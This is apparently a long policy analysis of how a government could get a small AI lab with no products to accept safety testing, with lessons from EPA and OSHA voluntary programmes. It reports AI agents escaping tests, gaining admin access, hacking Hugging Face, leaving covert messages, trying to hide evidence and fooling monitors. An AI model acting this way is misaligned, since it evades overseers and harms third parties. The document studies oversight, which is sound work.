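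No lab without products signed the accord, and there is no public sign that the White House asked one to. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several people who attended the September meeting without signing, including the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Jeff Bezos also attended. He helps run Project Prometheus, which doesn't seem to sell anything yet, but the newspaper describes him only as the founder of Amazon. Nvidia, an investor in SSI, signed only on its own behalf.

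The accord would suit a lab like SSI better than the executive order does, because its monitoring begins during training and doesn't depend on a launch. SSI could also choose its own auditor. Signing would also give SSI a place in the companies' regular meetings on safety standards, which matters if Congress later turns those standards into law.

But the accord gives government testers no access. The auditor reports to the company's board, so SSI could sign the accord and still turn CAISSI away. It might even use its auditor as an excuse to do so.

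### Has Washington weakened its own offer?

A government that imposes few rules on a lab has few exemptions to offer it. The White House can't waive California's law without Congress, and its executive order imposes no duties on SSI. If its efforts to remove state laws succeeded, they would reduce the burden on every developer, including those that refused testing.

A state that gives up compulsion also has to offer more of the other inducements. In the earlier example, access cost the lab $7.4 million and the state's help was worth an extra $2 million to it. If compulsory tests would cost the lab $60 million, it accepts voluntary ones only if refusing raises the chance of compulsion by at least 9 percentage points. If refusing raises it by only 1 point, the state has to offer another $4.8 million of help that the lab would not otherwise get.

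On the other hand, a lab may refuse voluntary tests because it fears they will lead to compulsory ones. Officials who had spent a year testing SSI's models would know much better how to write a law that covered them. If SSI believes section 3(c), it has less reason to worry about this, so granting access seems less risky.

But SSI can't rely on section 3(c) for very long. Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than two years before FutureSearch expects SSI to catch up with the leading models. Lawyers who advise AI companies are already cautious about the order. Ropes & Gray writes that it could harden into "de facto compliance expectations", and Levi and colleagues say it could become a foundation for more federal oversight. Levi and colleagues also warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage for government contracts and early access to federal cybersecurity help. That warning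 applies less to SSI than to OpenAI, because SSI wants no contracts.

A serious accident could quickly revive the threat of mandatory testing. If an escaped model shut down a hospital network, Congress might pass a testing law within months, and a lab that had refused tests would struggle to influence it. But SSI may consider this unlikely, or expect such a law to apply to it whatever it does now. Either way, the prospect of a law gives it little reason to accept tests today.

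The Great American AI Act could give Washington something to trade. Congress could define a large developer by computing power or money raised, so that the act's twice-yearly audits covered SSI, and then let a lab skip one audit a year if it gave CAISI access to its models. If an audit carried the same leak risk and took as much staff time as the tests in the example, skipping one would save SSI $7.4 million a year, just enough to cover a yearly round of government tests.

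## How much scrutiny have voluntary agreements produced?

No testing body has said that it examined a model from a lab that sells nothing, so the nearest evidence is the record of labs with products. The number of tests is a poor measure of scrutiny, which depends on how much testers can see, how early they see it, whether they are free to reach an unwelcome verdict, whether the public learns the result, and whether the lab changes anything. Commercial developers have let government testers look closely at their models and have fixed some of the faults the testers found. But the testers have mostly got access shortly before a launch, and the American results are now secret.

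### What testers have found

NIST announced its total of more than 40 evaluations without describing any of them.

CAISI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a web browser and other software on its user's behalf, is one of the better-documented cases. CAISI found two new security flaws, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a post by OpenAI. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. A real attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

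CAISI had studied the agent before its launch but found the flaws in the version already on sale. The account also comes mainly from OpenAI, which had an incentive to publicise a fault it had fixed in a day. Still, the company changed its product because of a government test, which is the purpose of such testing.

UK AISI published more detailed results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

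Another British test led to an incident in July 2026. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with their safety classifiers switched off. ajsai's *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately set up a malicious server. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The maintainer had rejected the code, and investigators found no harm.

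Testing with the classifiers off uncovered behaviour that a test of the commercial version might have missed. Customers never use these models that way, but a developer's own staff may well do so, and anyone who steals the model can.

It also shows that giving a government access to models carries a risk besides leaks. If one of SSI's models escaped from a government network and attacked a third party, SSI would share the blame for an accident it could not have prevented.

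### From late access to hurried access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give UK AISI pre-release access, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. By the end of 2024, UK AISI and its US counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases and published joint reports on both.

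Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The company replied that it had kept its commitments and that UK AISI and others checked its models. But it reportedly told *TIME* that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

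The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, because Google had called the March version "experimental". If a company with millions of users can argue about whether it has released a model, a promise to allow tests "before release" would require almost nothing of SSI.

Google DeepMind has since agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, so access now tends to come earlier than it did in 2024. The time allowed for testing can still be very short. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model, which can make their results less reliable.

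In a recent example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards late in the process, and UK AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) acknowledges that the updated safeguards may be sound, but argues that testers can do only limited good if they can't check whether a model is safe to release and the company has no duty to obey them.

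The GPT-5.5 problem would be less serious at SSI, which has no launch date to meet, so the testers could ask for another week. But nothing would stop the lab from postponing the tests indefinitely.

### The American reports stop

CAISI, the US testing body, used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need permission to test them or publish the result.

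In June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. According to the story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI was still evaluating models internally, and the White House had also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

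The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary testing framework. If the pause was only meant to last until then, it should have ended that month. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing and that the White House hadn't answered specific questions about it. By then, officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.

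Outside researchers therefore can't check the centre's methods, and the public can't tell whether a developer fixed the problems testers found. A lab that has never worked with CAISI would also want to see the kind of report it writes before giving it access, but recent examples are no longer public.

UK AISI kept publishing during 2026, including an account of its own embarrassing incident in July. Developers have continued to give it their models even though it may publish what it finds, so an institute that relies on voluntary access can still publish.

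The large American developers don't seem to find CAISI a burden. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power and publicly asked for it to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may find the tests useful, as it did for ChatGPT Agent. It may also prefer a small civilian office to the security agencies that might replace it. Analysts told the newspaper that developers could worry about security officials slowing their releases. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the second is a reason not to treat a lab's praise for its tester as evidence that the tests are strict.

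### The case for a secret framework

The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials briefed the major AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, said the next day that it had filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the document.

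Reed Albergotti, writing in Semafor, defended the secrecy. He argued that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody fully understands how large language models work and no laboratory or agency can certify one as safe. He compared AI to aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents, research and regulation made flying safe. He also thought the framework was mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what AI can do, especially in attacking and defending computer networks, and that a government would reasonably want to keep this private.

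The second argument is stronger for the tests than for the rules around them. If CAISSI published its hacking questions, developers could train their models on them and criminals could study them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who runs the tests, how long they take, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Albergotti acknowledges the critics' comparison with medicines and cars, which governments don't approve using secret methods.

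His first argument is also awkward for the government. If the framework contains little, the government would lose little by publishing it. And if its main purpose is to give the security agencies a head start, it serves more to collect intelligence about AI than to check whether developers are careful.

In a letter of 3 August, reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. Their concerns went beyond testing to restrictions on who could use the models. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The senators said OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks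 with officials.

There is no public evidence that a voluntary test led to either restriction. But a lab can't rule out that a worrying test result would lead to one, because it doesn't know what the government does with the results. For SSI, a restriction could be worse than losing customers, because an order as broad as Anthropic's, read literally, would bar foreign researchers from using their own lab's models. That would include most of the Tel Aviv office and perhaps Sutskever.

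### Tests before a launch miss what happens inside

In 2026 AI agents did real damage before their developers had released them. OpenAI's case began in May, according to the Center for AI Safety, when agents in separate hacking tests found ways to leave each other messages. The messages seem to have started when researchers forgot to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask other models for it.

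Some of the agents then gained administrator privileges on OpenAI's systems, and on 4 July their changes caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the privileges and removed the message board. Within days the agents built another, and they later reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Records of their reasoning suggest that some of them recognised they were going beyond the test and carried on anyway.

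OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in, according to members of Congress quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Anthropic then looked through its records and found that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and Meta found similar incidents.

A test tied to a launch would probably have come too late. If OpenAI had planned a 1 September release for the model behind the attack, the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 would have opened on 2 August, weeks after the break-in. A test then might have shown that the model was good at hacking, but it would not have shown that hundreds of copies of it had been exchanging notes since the spring.

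Internal versions may also have fewer protections than the ones on sale. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs haven't necessarily been through much safety testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Chan said only that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some incidents.

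Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers and hopes to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its reasoning is still persuasive. Much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. A tester who only has the model can't examine those procedures.

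METR, another outside evaluator, ran into a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) warned that a later model with fewer such incidents could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. A test before release can't show whether a model has improved or is evading the monitoring, since that requires "deep access to internal systems".

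SSI faces the same risk if it uses its own models as agents. It has fewer staff than OpenAI to supervise them, although it presumably also runs far fewer agents.

### What four companies showed METR

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies rather than particular models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals that don't depend on model launches.

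METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so METR thought a current model would find it very hard to do the same, because the company can read its reasoning.

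METR was unusually frank about the terms:

- A company could leave the exercise at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought it highly relevant to the conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies.
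- The companies couldn't veto the final report, as they could with some of METR's earlier evaluations.

These terms left METR less independent than a government inspector with legal powers, but none of the four companies had the right to approve the conclusion it published about them. METR has since listed a second exercise, for August to October 2026, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

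### Evaluators inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the access they would actually get. Four organisations would look at the company's training and its internal use of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms.

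| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Covers one training run, which is narrower than METR proposed |
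| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; can't tell the public about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors can see unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and records from monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is more access than any testing body is publicly known to have had. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

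Critics say the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR story, reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of quietly backing away from its promise.

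OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, but none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". If his number is right, outsiders had heard of only a small fraction of the incidents.

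### Which of these methods would work at SSI

METR's review of four companies is probably the easiest of these methods to use at a lab with no products, because it needs neither a launch nor customers. SSI would object most to METR's question about how fast its AI is improving, since the answer could tell a rival whether Sutskever's approach works. Anonymity wouldn't protect SSI much in a report that also covered four giant companies, because a remark about a participant with 50 staff and no users would identify it.

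The testers could agree to leave that question out and still learn how the lab uses its agents and who watches them. But they would lose a useful warning sign, because they would want to visit a lab more often if its models suddenly started improving faster.

Restrictions on talking to staff would do more harm at a small lab. At OpenAI, an evaluator who can speak to 30 approved employees misses most of the company, but can still compare accounts from several teams. SSI might have only three or four people who know how its agents are supervised. If one of them confided doubts to the evaluators, the managers could easily guess who it was. Evaluators would need the right to talk to everybody, so that no single conversation would stand out.

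Apollo's team at OpenAI had six evaluators. A team that size would equal more than a tenth of SSI's workforce, so one or two people making repeated short visits would suit SSI better.

The test that METR's researcher ran at Anthropic may be the most promising one to copy. A government tester could act as an agent trying to get out, working from a terminal in Palo Alto, and record whether anyone noticed. The tester would need some knowledge of SSI's network, which is sensitive, but wouldn't need to know how SSI trains its models or what it has discovered. SSI would also learn whether its alarms work.

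## When does the bargain become patronage, and what terms prevent it?

A government that wanted to do safety testing at SSI would have to give the lab something in return, and outsiders can't easily tell a payment for access from a favour. Suppose the Energy Department gives a lab cheap electricity. The exchange is fair if the lab lets testers in and would lose the discount by turning them away. It is patronage if the lab gets the discount because its chief executive praises the president, or because officials like to be seen with a famous scientist. It is regulatory capture if the lab does let testers in, but they have come to think their job is to help the lab succeed.

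Patronage and capture differ mainly in which side has power over the other. A patron can withdraw the favour, so the lab has to keep him happy. A captured agency has adopted the industry's view, and its officials may not have noticed. A new president usually ends patronage or passes it to new friends, but capture can last through several governments because the companies remain and officials still hope to work for them.

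Four signs suggest that a bargain has gone wrong in one of these ways:

- officials won't say how they choose who gets a benefit
- labs keep the benefit after they refuse tests
- the testers answer to the people who hand out the benefits
- no bad finding has ever cost a lab anything or made it change

None of these proves much alone. A government can have good reasons for secrecy, and tests of a careful lab may never find a problem. But if all four are present, an honest bargain would look the same as a corrupt one.

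American regulators have offered rewards to companies that volunteer for decades, and auditors and academics have examined two of the programmes closely.

### Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 to reward factories and other sites that did more for the environment than the law required. Members needed a good legal record, a formal system for managing their effects on the environment and some contact with their neighbours. They also had to promise improvements of their own choosing, normally four. In return, the agency praised them in public, let them fly a special flag, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some of their paperwork. Some members could keep hazardous waste on site for two or three times the usual limit.

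Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied the programme in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, partly with the agency's money. The programme had 783 members over its life. Five organisations, the largest of which was the Postal Service, accounted for 142 of the 547 members left at the end.

Joining was fairly easy. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, the agency accepted 75% of applicants based on a 29-page form, without visiting them first. It made about 250 visits in all, so at least two-thirds of members never had one.

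The agency called these sites top performers, but it didn't ask on the form how a site compared with others in its industry. When the EPA's inspector general made a rough comparison in 2007, 5 of 27 members released more toxic pollution than the average for their industry, and 13 of 35 had more trouble complying with the law. Only 2 of 30 had kept all the promises they made when they joined.

Coglianese and Nash also compared five members with five similar sites that had never applied, and surveyed several thousand sites, of which 678 replied. They found no evidence that members did systematically better for the environment. Members differed from the others in that they liked dealing with outsiders and valued the government's praise. In the survey, applicants and other firms rated the benefit of fewer inspections almost the same (3.2), but applicants rated recognition as a top performer higher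 than the others did (4.2 versus 3.6).

The EPA defended the programme. Members reported saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and about 367,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases, often in areas no rule covered. The agency said many of the promises were deliberately ambitious, and members in the inspector general's sample had kept more than half of them. Most of the sample also did better than their industry's average. According to a summary carried by the bookseller Menrva Books (2010), a RAND assessment found "mixed success" and urged the agency to keep looking for new approaches.

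These are reasonable points, but nobody knows how much of the savings would have happened anyway. Several managers told Coglianese and Nash that joining was easy because they already did most of what the agency asked. Lisa Jackson, whom President Obama chose to run the EPA, called Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value" and closed it in 2009.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

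The EPA had modelled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, has run VPP since 1982, and about 2,200 worksites belonged at the end of 2015. OSHA exempts members from routine inspections but can still inspect them after a complaint, a serious injury or a death.

OSHA checks applicants more carefully than the EPA did. A team usually spends four days at the site, walking through it and interviewing workers. Managers from other member sites often sit on the team, which saves OSHA money but lets members help choose new members. At the four regional offices that kept count, between 83% and 99% of applicants got in.

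OSHA also compares an applicant's rate of injuries and illnesses with its industry's, but the test is lenient. Since 2003, a site has passed if its three-year average is below the national industry rate for any one of the last three years. In the petroleum industry, the national rate was 2.5 cases per 100 workers in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. Under this rule, a refinery that averaged 3.6 over those years would have passed, even though the industry averaged about 2.5.

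In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary of the figures, 12% of sites had at least one average injury or illness rate higher than their industry's, and 32 workers had died at member sites between 2003 and 2008. Safety News Alert, a trade publication, reports that workers had died at 30 sites and that OSHA had let 17 of those sites stay in the programme. At one of the 17, three workers had died in separate accidents. Another had broken ten rules in connection with a death. Seven of those violations were serious, and one of the ten concerned errors in the site's injury records.

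Four years later, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General found in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) that 13% of members had stayed in despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. A site with high injury rates could stay for up to six years. The auditors also checked some of the injury rates that OSHA relied on against the original documents, and 60% were wrong by more than half, the trade magazine ISHN reported. They picked that sample by judgement, so 60% may be too high for the programme as a whole.

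OSHA had reasons to keep doubtful members. In 2002 its head, John Henshaw, set a goal of 8,000 sites, about ten times the existing number, and headquarters began giving regional offices recruitment targets. Seven of OSHA's own area offices joined between 2005 and 2008. By August 2015 about 1,421 sites had left the programme, but OSHA had expelled only 31 and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates. Some of the others may have left after an official privately suggested it, which wouldn't show in the figures.

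The programme's defenders also have a case. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time of the 2013 audit, accepted its recommendations but said that the "vast majority" of members had exemplary systems, according to Safety+Health's *Washington Update*. This is consistent with the audit, which found no such problem at 87% of members. OSHA also has only about 2,200 inspectors for 8 million workplaces, or one for every 3,600. Most employers probably never get as much attention from OSHA as a four-day visit, so a site that gives up the small chance of a routine inspection for a guaranteed visit may be under closer scrutiny than before.

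OSHA's checks also improved. From July 2013 to September 2016, 23 of 1,410 members reported a death or a catastrophe, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) found that OSHA had followed up properly on all 23. The office was still concerned that OSHA could miss accidents involving contract workers.

### What the volunteers had in common

A programme that rewards volunteers seems to attract organisations that like government attention. SSI is nearly the opposite, since it publishes almost nothing and has no customers who would notice a badge. A government badge for responsible AI labs would probably attract the developers that already have products and press offices. A testing body should instead choose which labs to approach by how powerful their models are, pay them for access, and avoid suggesting that a lab is safe because it agreed to testing.

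Coglianese and Nash also describe a paradox of participation. Regulators make bigger rewards harder to qualify for, because rewarding an unworthy company would embarrass them, and firms then decide that the reward isn't worth the trouble. SunWise, an EPA scheme that offered almost nothing and asked little, had about 13,000 members, while Sustainable Futures, which offered real relief from regulation, had eight. The two schemes appealed to very different groups, so this is weak evidence, but the reasoning fits a lab with no products well. Officials who gave SSI a large benefit would need to show something in return, and SSI is least willing to give the kind of access that outsiders can see.

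Low membership matters less for AI, because the EPA wanted to change the behaviour of hundreds of thousands of sites, while a testing body needs only the few labs with the strongest models. But testers can still measure success by membership, as OSHA did. An official judged by the number of agreements signed has a reason to overlook a lab that breaks one.

In both programmes, outside critics or auditors exposed the problems, and the officials who ran them defended them. GAO could review CAISSI's agreements in the same way, and could give Congress a secret version of its findings if necessary. It would need a written record of what each lab had promised and received.

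### Who do the American testers answer to?

CAISSI's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, according to the Associated Press, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, has been acting director since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the government had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

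The White House controls many of the favours an AI company might want. It is trying to get rid of state AI laws, it has told agencies to support large data centres, and it negotiated the accord that six companies signed in September. A tester who reports to the White House answers to the body that grants the favours, which is the third sign on the list.

In one sense this was always true, because the Commerce Department also answers to the president. But a formal chain of command leaves memos and budget requests that Congress can ask for. If a White House official calls to suggest a softer finding, there may be no record of the request. An acting director who also runs another agency is in a weak position to refuse. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry, though they didn't cite a case where this had happened.

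Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit, because CAISSI has little money and borrows its weapons experts from agencies it can't command, which would probably lend them faster if the White House asked. A less independent tester with ten times the money and the best experts might learn more than a neglected office that nobody interferes with.

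The administration has already asked Congress to increase the centre's budget, though nothing suggests that the request depends on whom the staff report to. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The centre still wasn't publishing in November, and it isn't clear why the pause has lasted so long.

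In October 2026 President Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. Because the Pentagon buys AI, it has its own reasons to want a particular test result. SSI might also be alarmed that the head of the country's intelligence agencies would be close to the people examining its models.

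There is no public evidence that any lab has received a favour for loyalty through CAISI. There is slightly more reason to suspect capture, since OpenAI lobbied for the centre that tests it, but OpenAI also fixed the flaws the centre found. Without published reports, though, outsiders couldn't tell if favouritism or capture had happened.

### Choosing trusted partners

Under Executive Order 14409, the government and a developer together choose "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to a model with advanced hacking skills. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no public criteria for choosing them.

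The choice of who gets a model early could be worth a lot. Suppose two banks use the same software, and a new model can find a serious flaw in it. If one bank gets the model a month early, it can repair the flaw while the other stays exposed. Officials might pick the first bank because it handles more payments or because its chairman is a friend of the president, and the second bank would have no way to find out which. The developer would also be tempted to nominate its best customers.

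The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a company does, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. For example, a rule might cover any company that processes payments for more than 50 banks. The government could still keep the list of partners secret so that hackers don't learn whom to attack, but it's hard to see whom it would protect by keeping the criteria secret.

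The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. With nobody checking, a director could apply the threshold more strictly to a lab the president disliked than to one run by a friend. Secrecy is easier to justify here, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The Federation wants research centres to check the government's assessments, which they could do without revealing the threshold, though it admits that this would take more time and money. The danger of favouritism is also fairly small for now, since developers can ignore the framework.

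### An agreement for a lab of 50 people

Take a lab like SSI, with 50 staff and nothing to sell. It and the American government could agree on terms like these:

1. The lab tells the testing body when one of its models first passes 10^26 training operations, and again at 3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26. It also does so before first letting a new model work unsupervised on its own research.
2. Each time, two testers spend three weeks at the lab. They can use the model without its safeguards and talk to any employee.
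3. After each visit another agency gives the lab one instalment of help, whatever the testers found.
4. Both sides publish the agreement. Every six months the testing body also publishes a list of the visits it made and the help the lab received, for events at least six months old.
5. The testers can report a serious danger to CISA and to the congressional intelligence committees without asking anyone's permission.
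6. The agreement ends after three years unless both sides sign a new one.

Training milestones replace a launch date as the trigger for testing. If the lab trained a single model on 45,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would pass the three computing milestones after about 26, 77 and 231 days. If each visit occupied two engineers for a month, the three visits would use about 1% of the staff's working year. Fixed milestones also stop the lab from delaying testers, and stop officials from visiting labs they dislike more often than labs they favor.

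But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train in January 2027 would take about an eighth as many two years later, and could fall below the first milestone. The trigger for unsupervised work is meant to catch such a model. Testers would also depend on the lab to tell them when it passed a milestone. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and an accountant could compare the lab's reports with its chip and electricity bills once a year, but a small team could probably still describe a large training run as several smaller ones.

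Paying in stages protects both sides from broken promises. Suppose each visit costs the lab $7.4 million, as in the earlier example, and each instalment is worth $10 million that it wouldn't otherwise get. If the government delivered all $30 million of help at the start, the lab could take it and refuse the visits. If it delivered everything at the end, the lab would have to bear $22.2 million in costs while trusting that the help would come. With instalments, the lab never risks more than the cost of one visit. The help has to be something the government would actually withhold, such as a discount on electricity or the next stage of a secure room.

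The agreement's worst weakness is that the lab can still skip the visit it fears most. Skipping a visit saves the lab $7.4 million and costs it $10 million, a net loss of only $2.6 million. If the lab is worth $32 billion and thinks a bad result could lower that by 1%, skipping the visit protects $320 million. The government could make later instalments larger, but it could hardly make them large enough to outweigh that.

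Officials would find it harder to trade help for a favorable report if one agency provided the help and another tested the models. The Energy Department could provide the electricity or the secure room, while CAISSI would certify only that the lab had given the access it promised. The certificate would list the models tested, how long the testers had and which employees they met, so that a lab couldn't qualify by giving brief access to an old model. It wouldn't report how well the models performed. The Commerce Department shouldn't provide any of the help, because it houses CAISSI.

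However, the energy secretary and the commerce secretary both work for the president, who could tell one to be generous to a lab and the other to go easy on it. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, but that offers limited protection. Trump fired James Comey as FBI director less than four years into a ten-year term. A research centre such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would be more independent of the White House, though it too depends on a government sponsor.

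Publishing the terms and a list of visits would keep the criteria from being secret. Any other lab could read what labs get for granting access and ask for the same terms, and a journalist could check whether a lab that had refused a visit still got its cheap electricity. The list runs six months behind because SSI would worry that rivals could work out its progress from the dates of the visits. Even with the delay, rivals would learn something about a lab that otherwise discloses nothing, and the public would learn that a test had happened but not what the testers found.

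The testers' right to report danger is for cases where the lab or the White House would prefer silence. The agreement should define reportable dangers in advance, such as a model that breaks out of the test environment or one that weapons experts think would really help someone build a weapon. The lab could have two weeks to respond unless the danger was immediate. This would give the testers more freedom than the evaluators inside OpenAI, who can't publish some of what employees tell them unless they confirm it another way.

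The right to go to Congress only helps if a tester is willing to use it. A tester who has watched one director fired within days may decide not to go over the White House's head. If she does go, the committees can hold a hearing, but nobody can order the lab to stop. The right also makes a lab more likely to skip the visit, since it has more to fear from a tester who can talk.

To keep a benefit from becoming permanent, the agreement has to end by default, so that an official who wants to continue the help must sign something and give reasons. A renewal requirement is not enough on its own: Performance Track required members to renew every three years and VPP every three to five, but OSHA still let VPP sites with bad injury rates stay for up to six years.

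The drawback is that the lab can let the agreement lapse at a convenient moment. If SSI signed in January 2027, the agreement would end in January 2030, more than a year before FutureSearch expects SSI to catch up with the leading models. The government could ask for one more visit at the first milestone after the end date, and require the lab to repay the last instalment if it refuses. But a lab that has raised $8 billion could easily afford to repay a $10 million instalment to keep testers out.

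### What compulsory access would change

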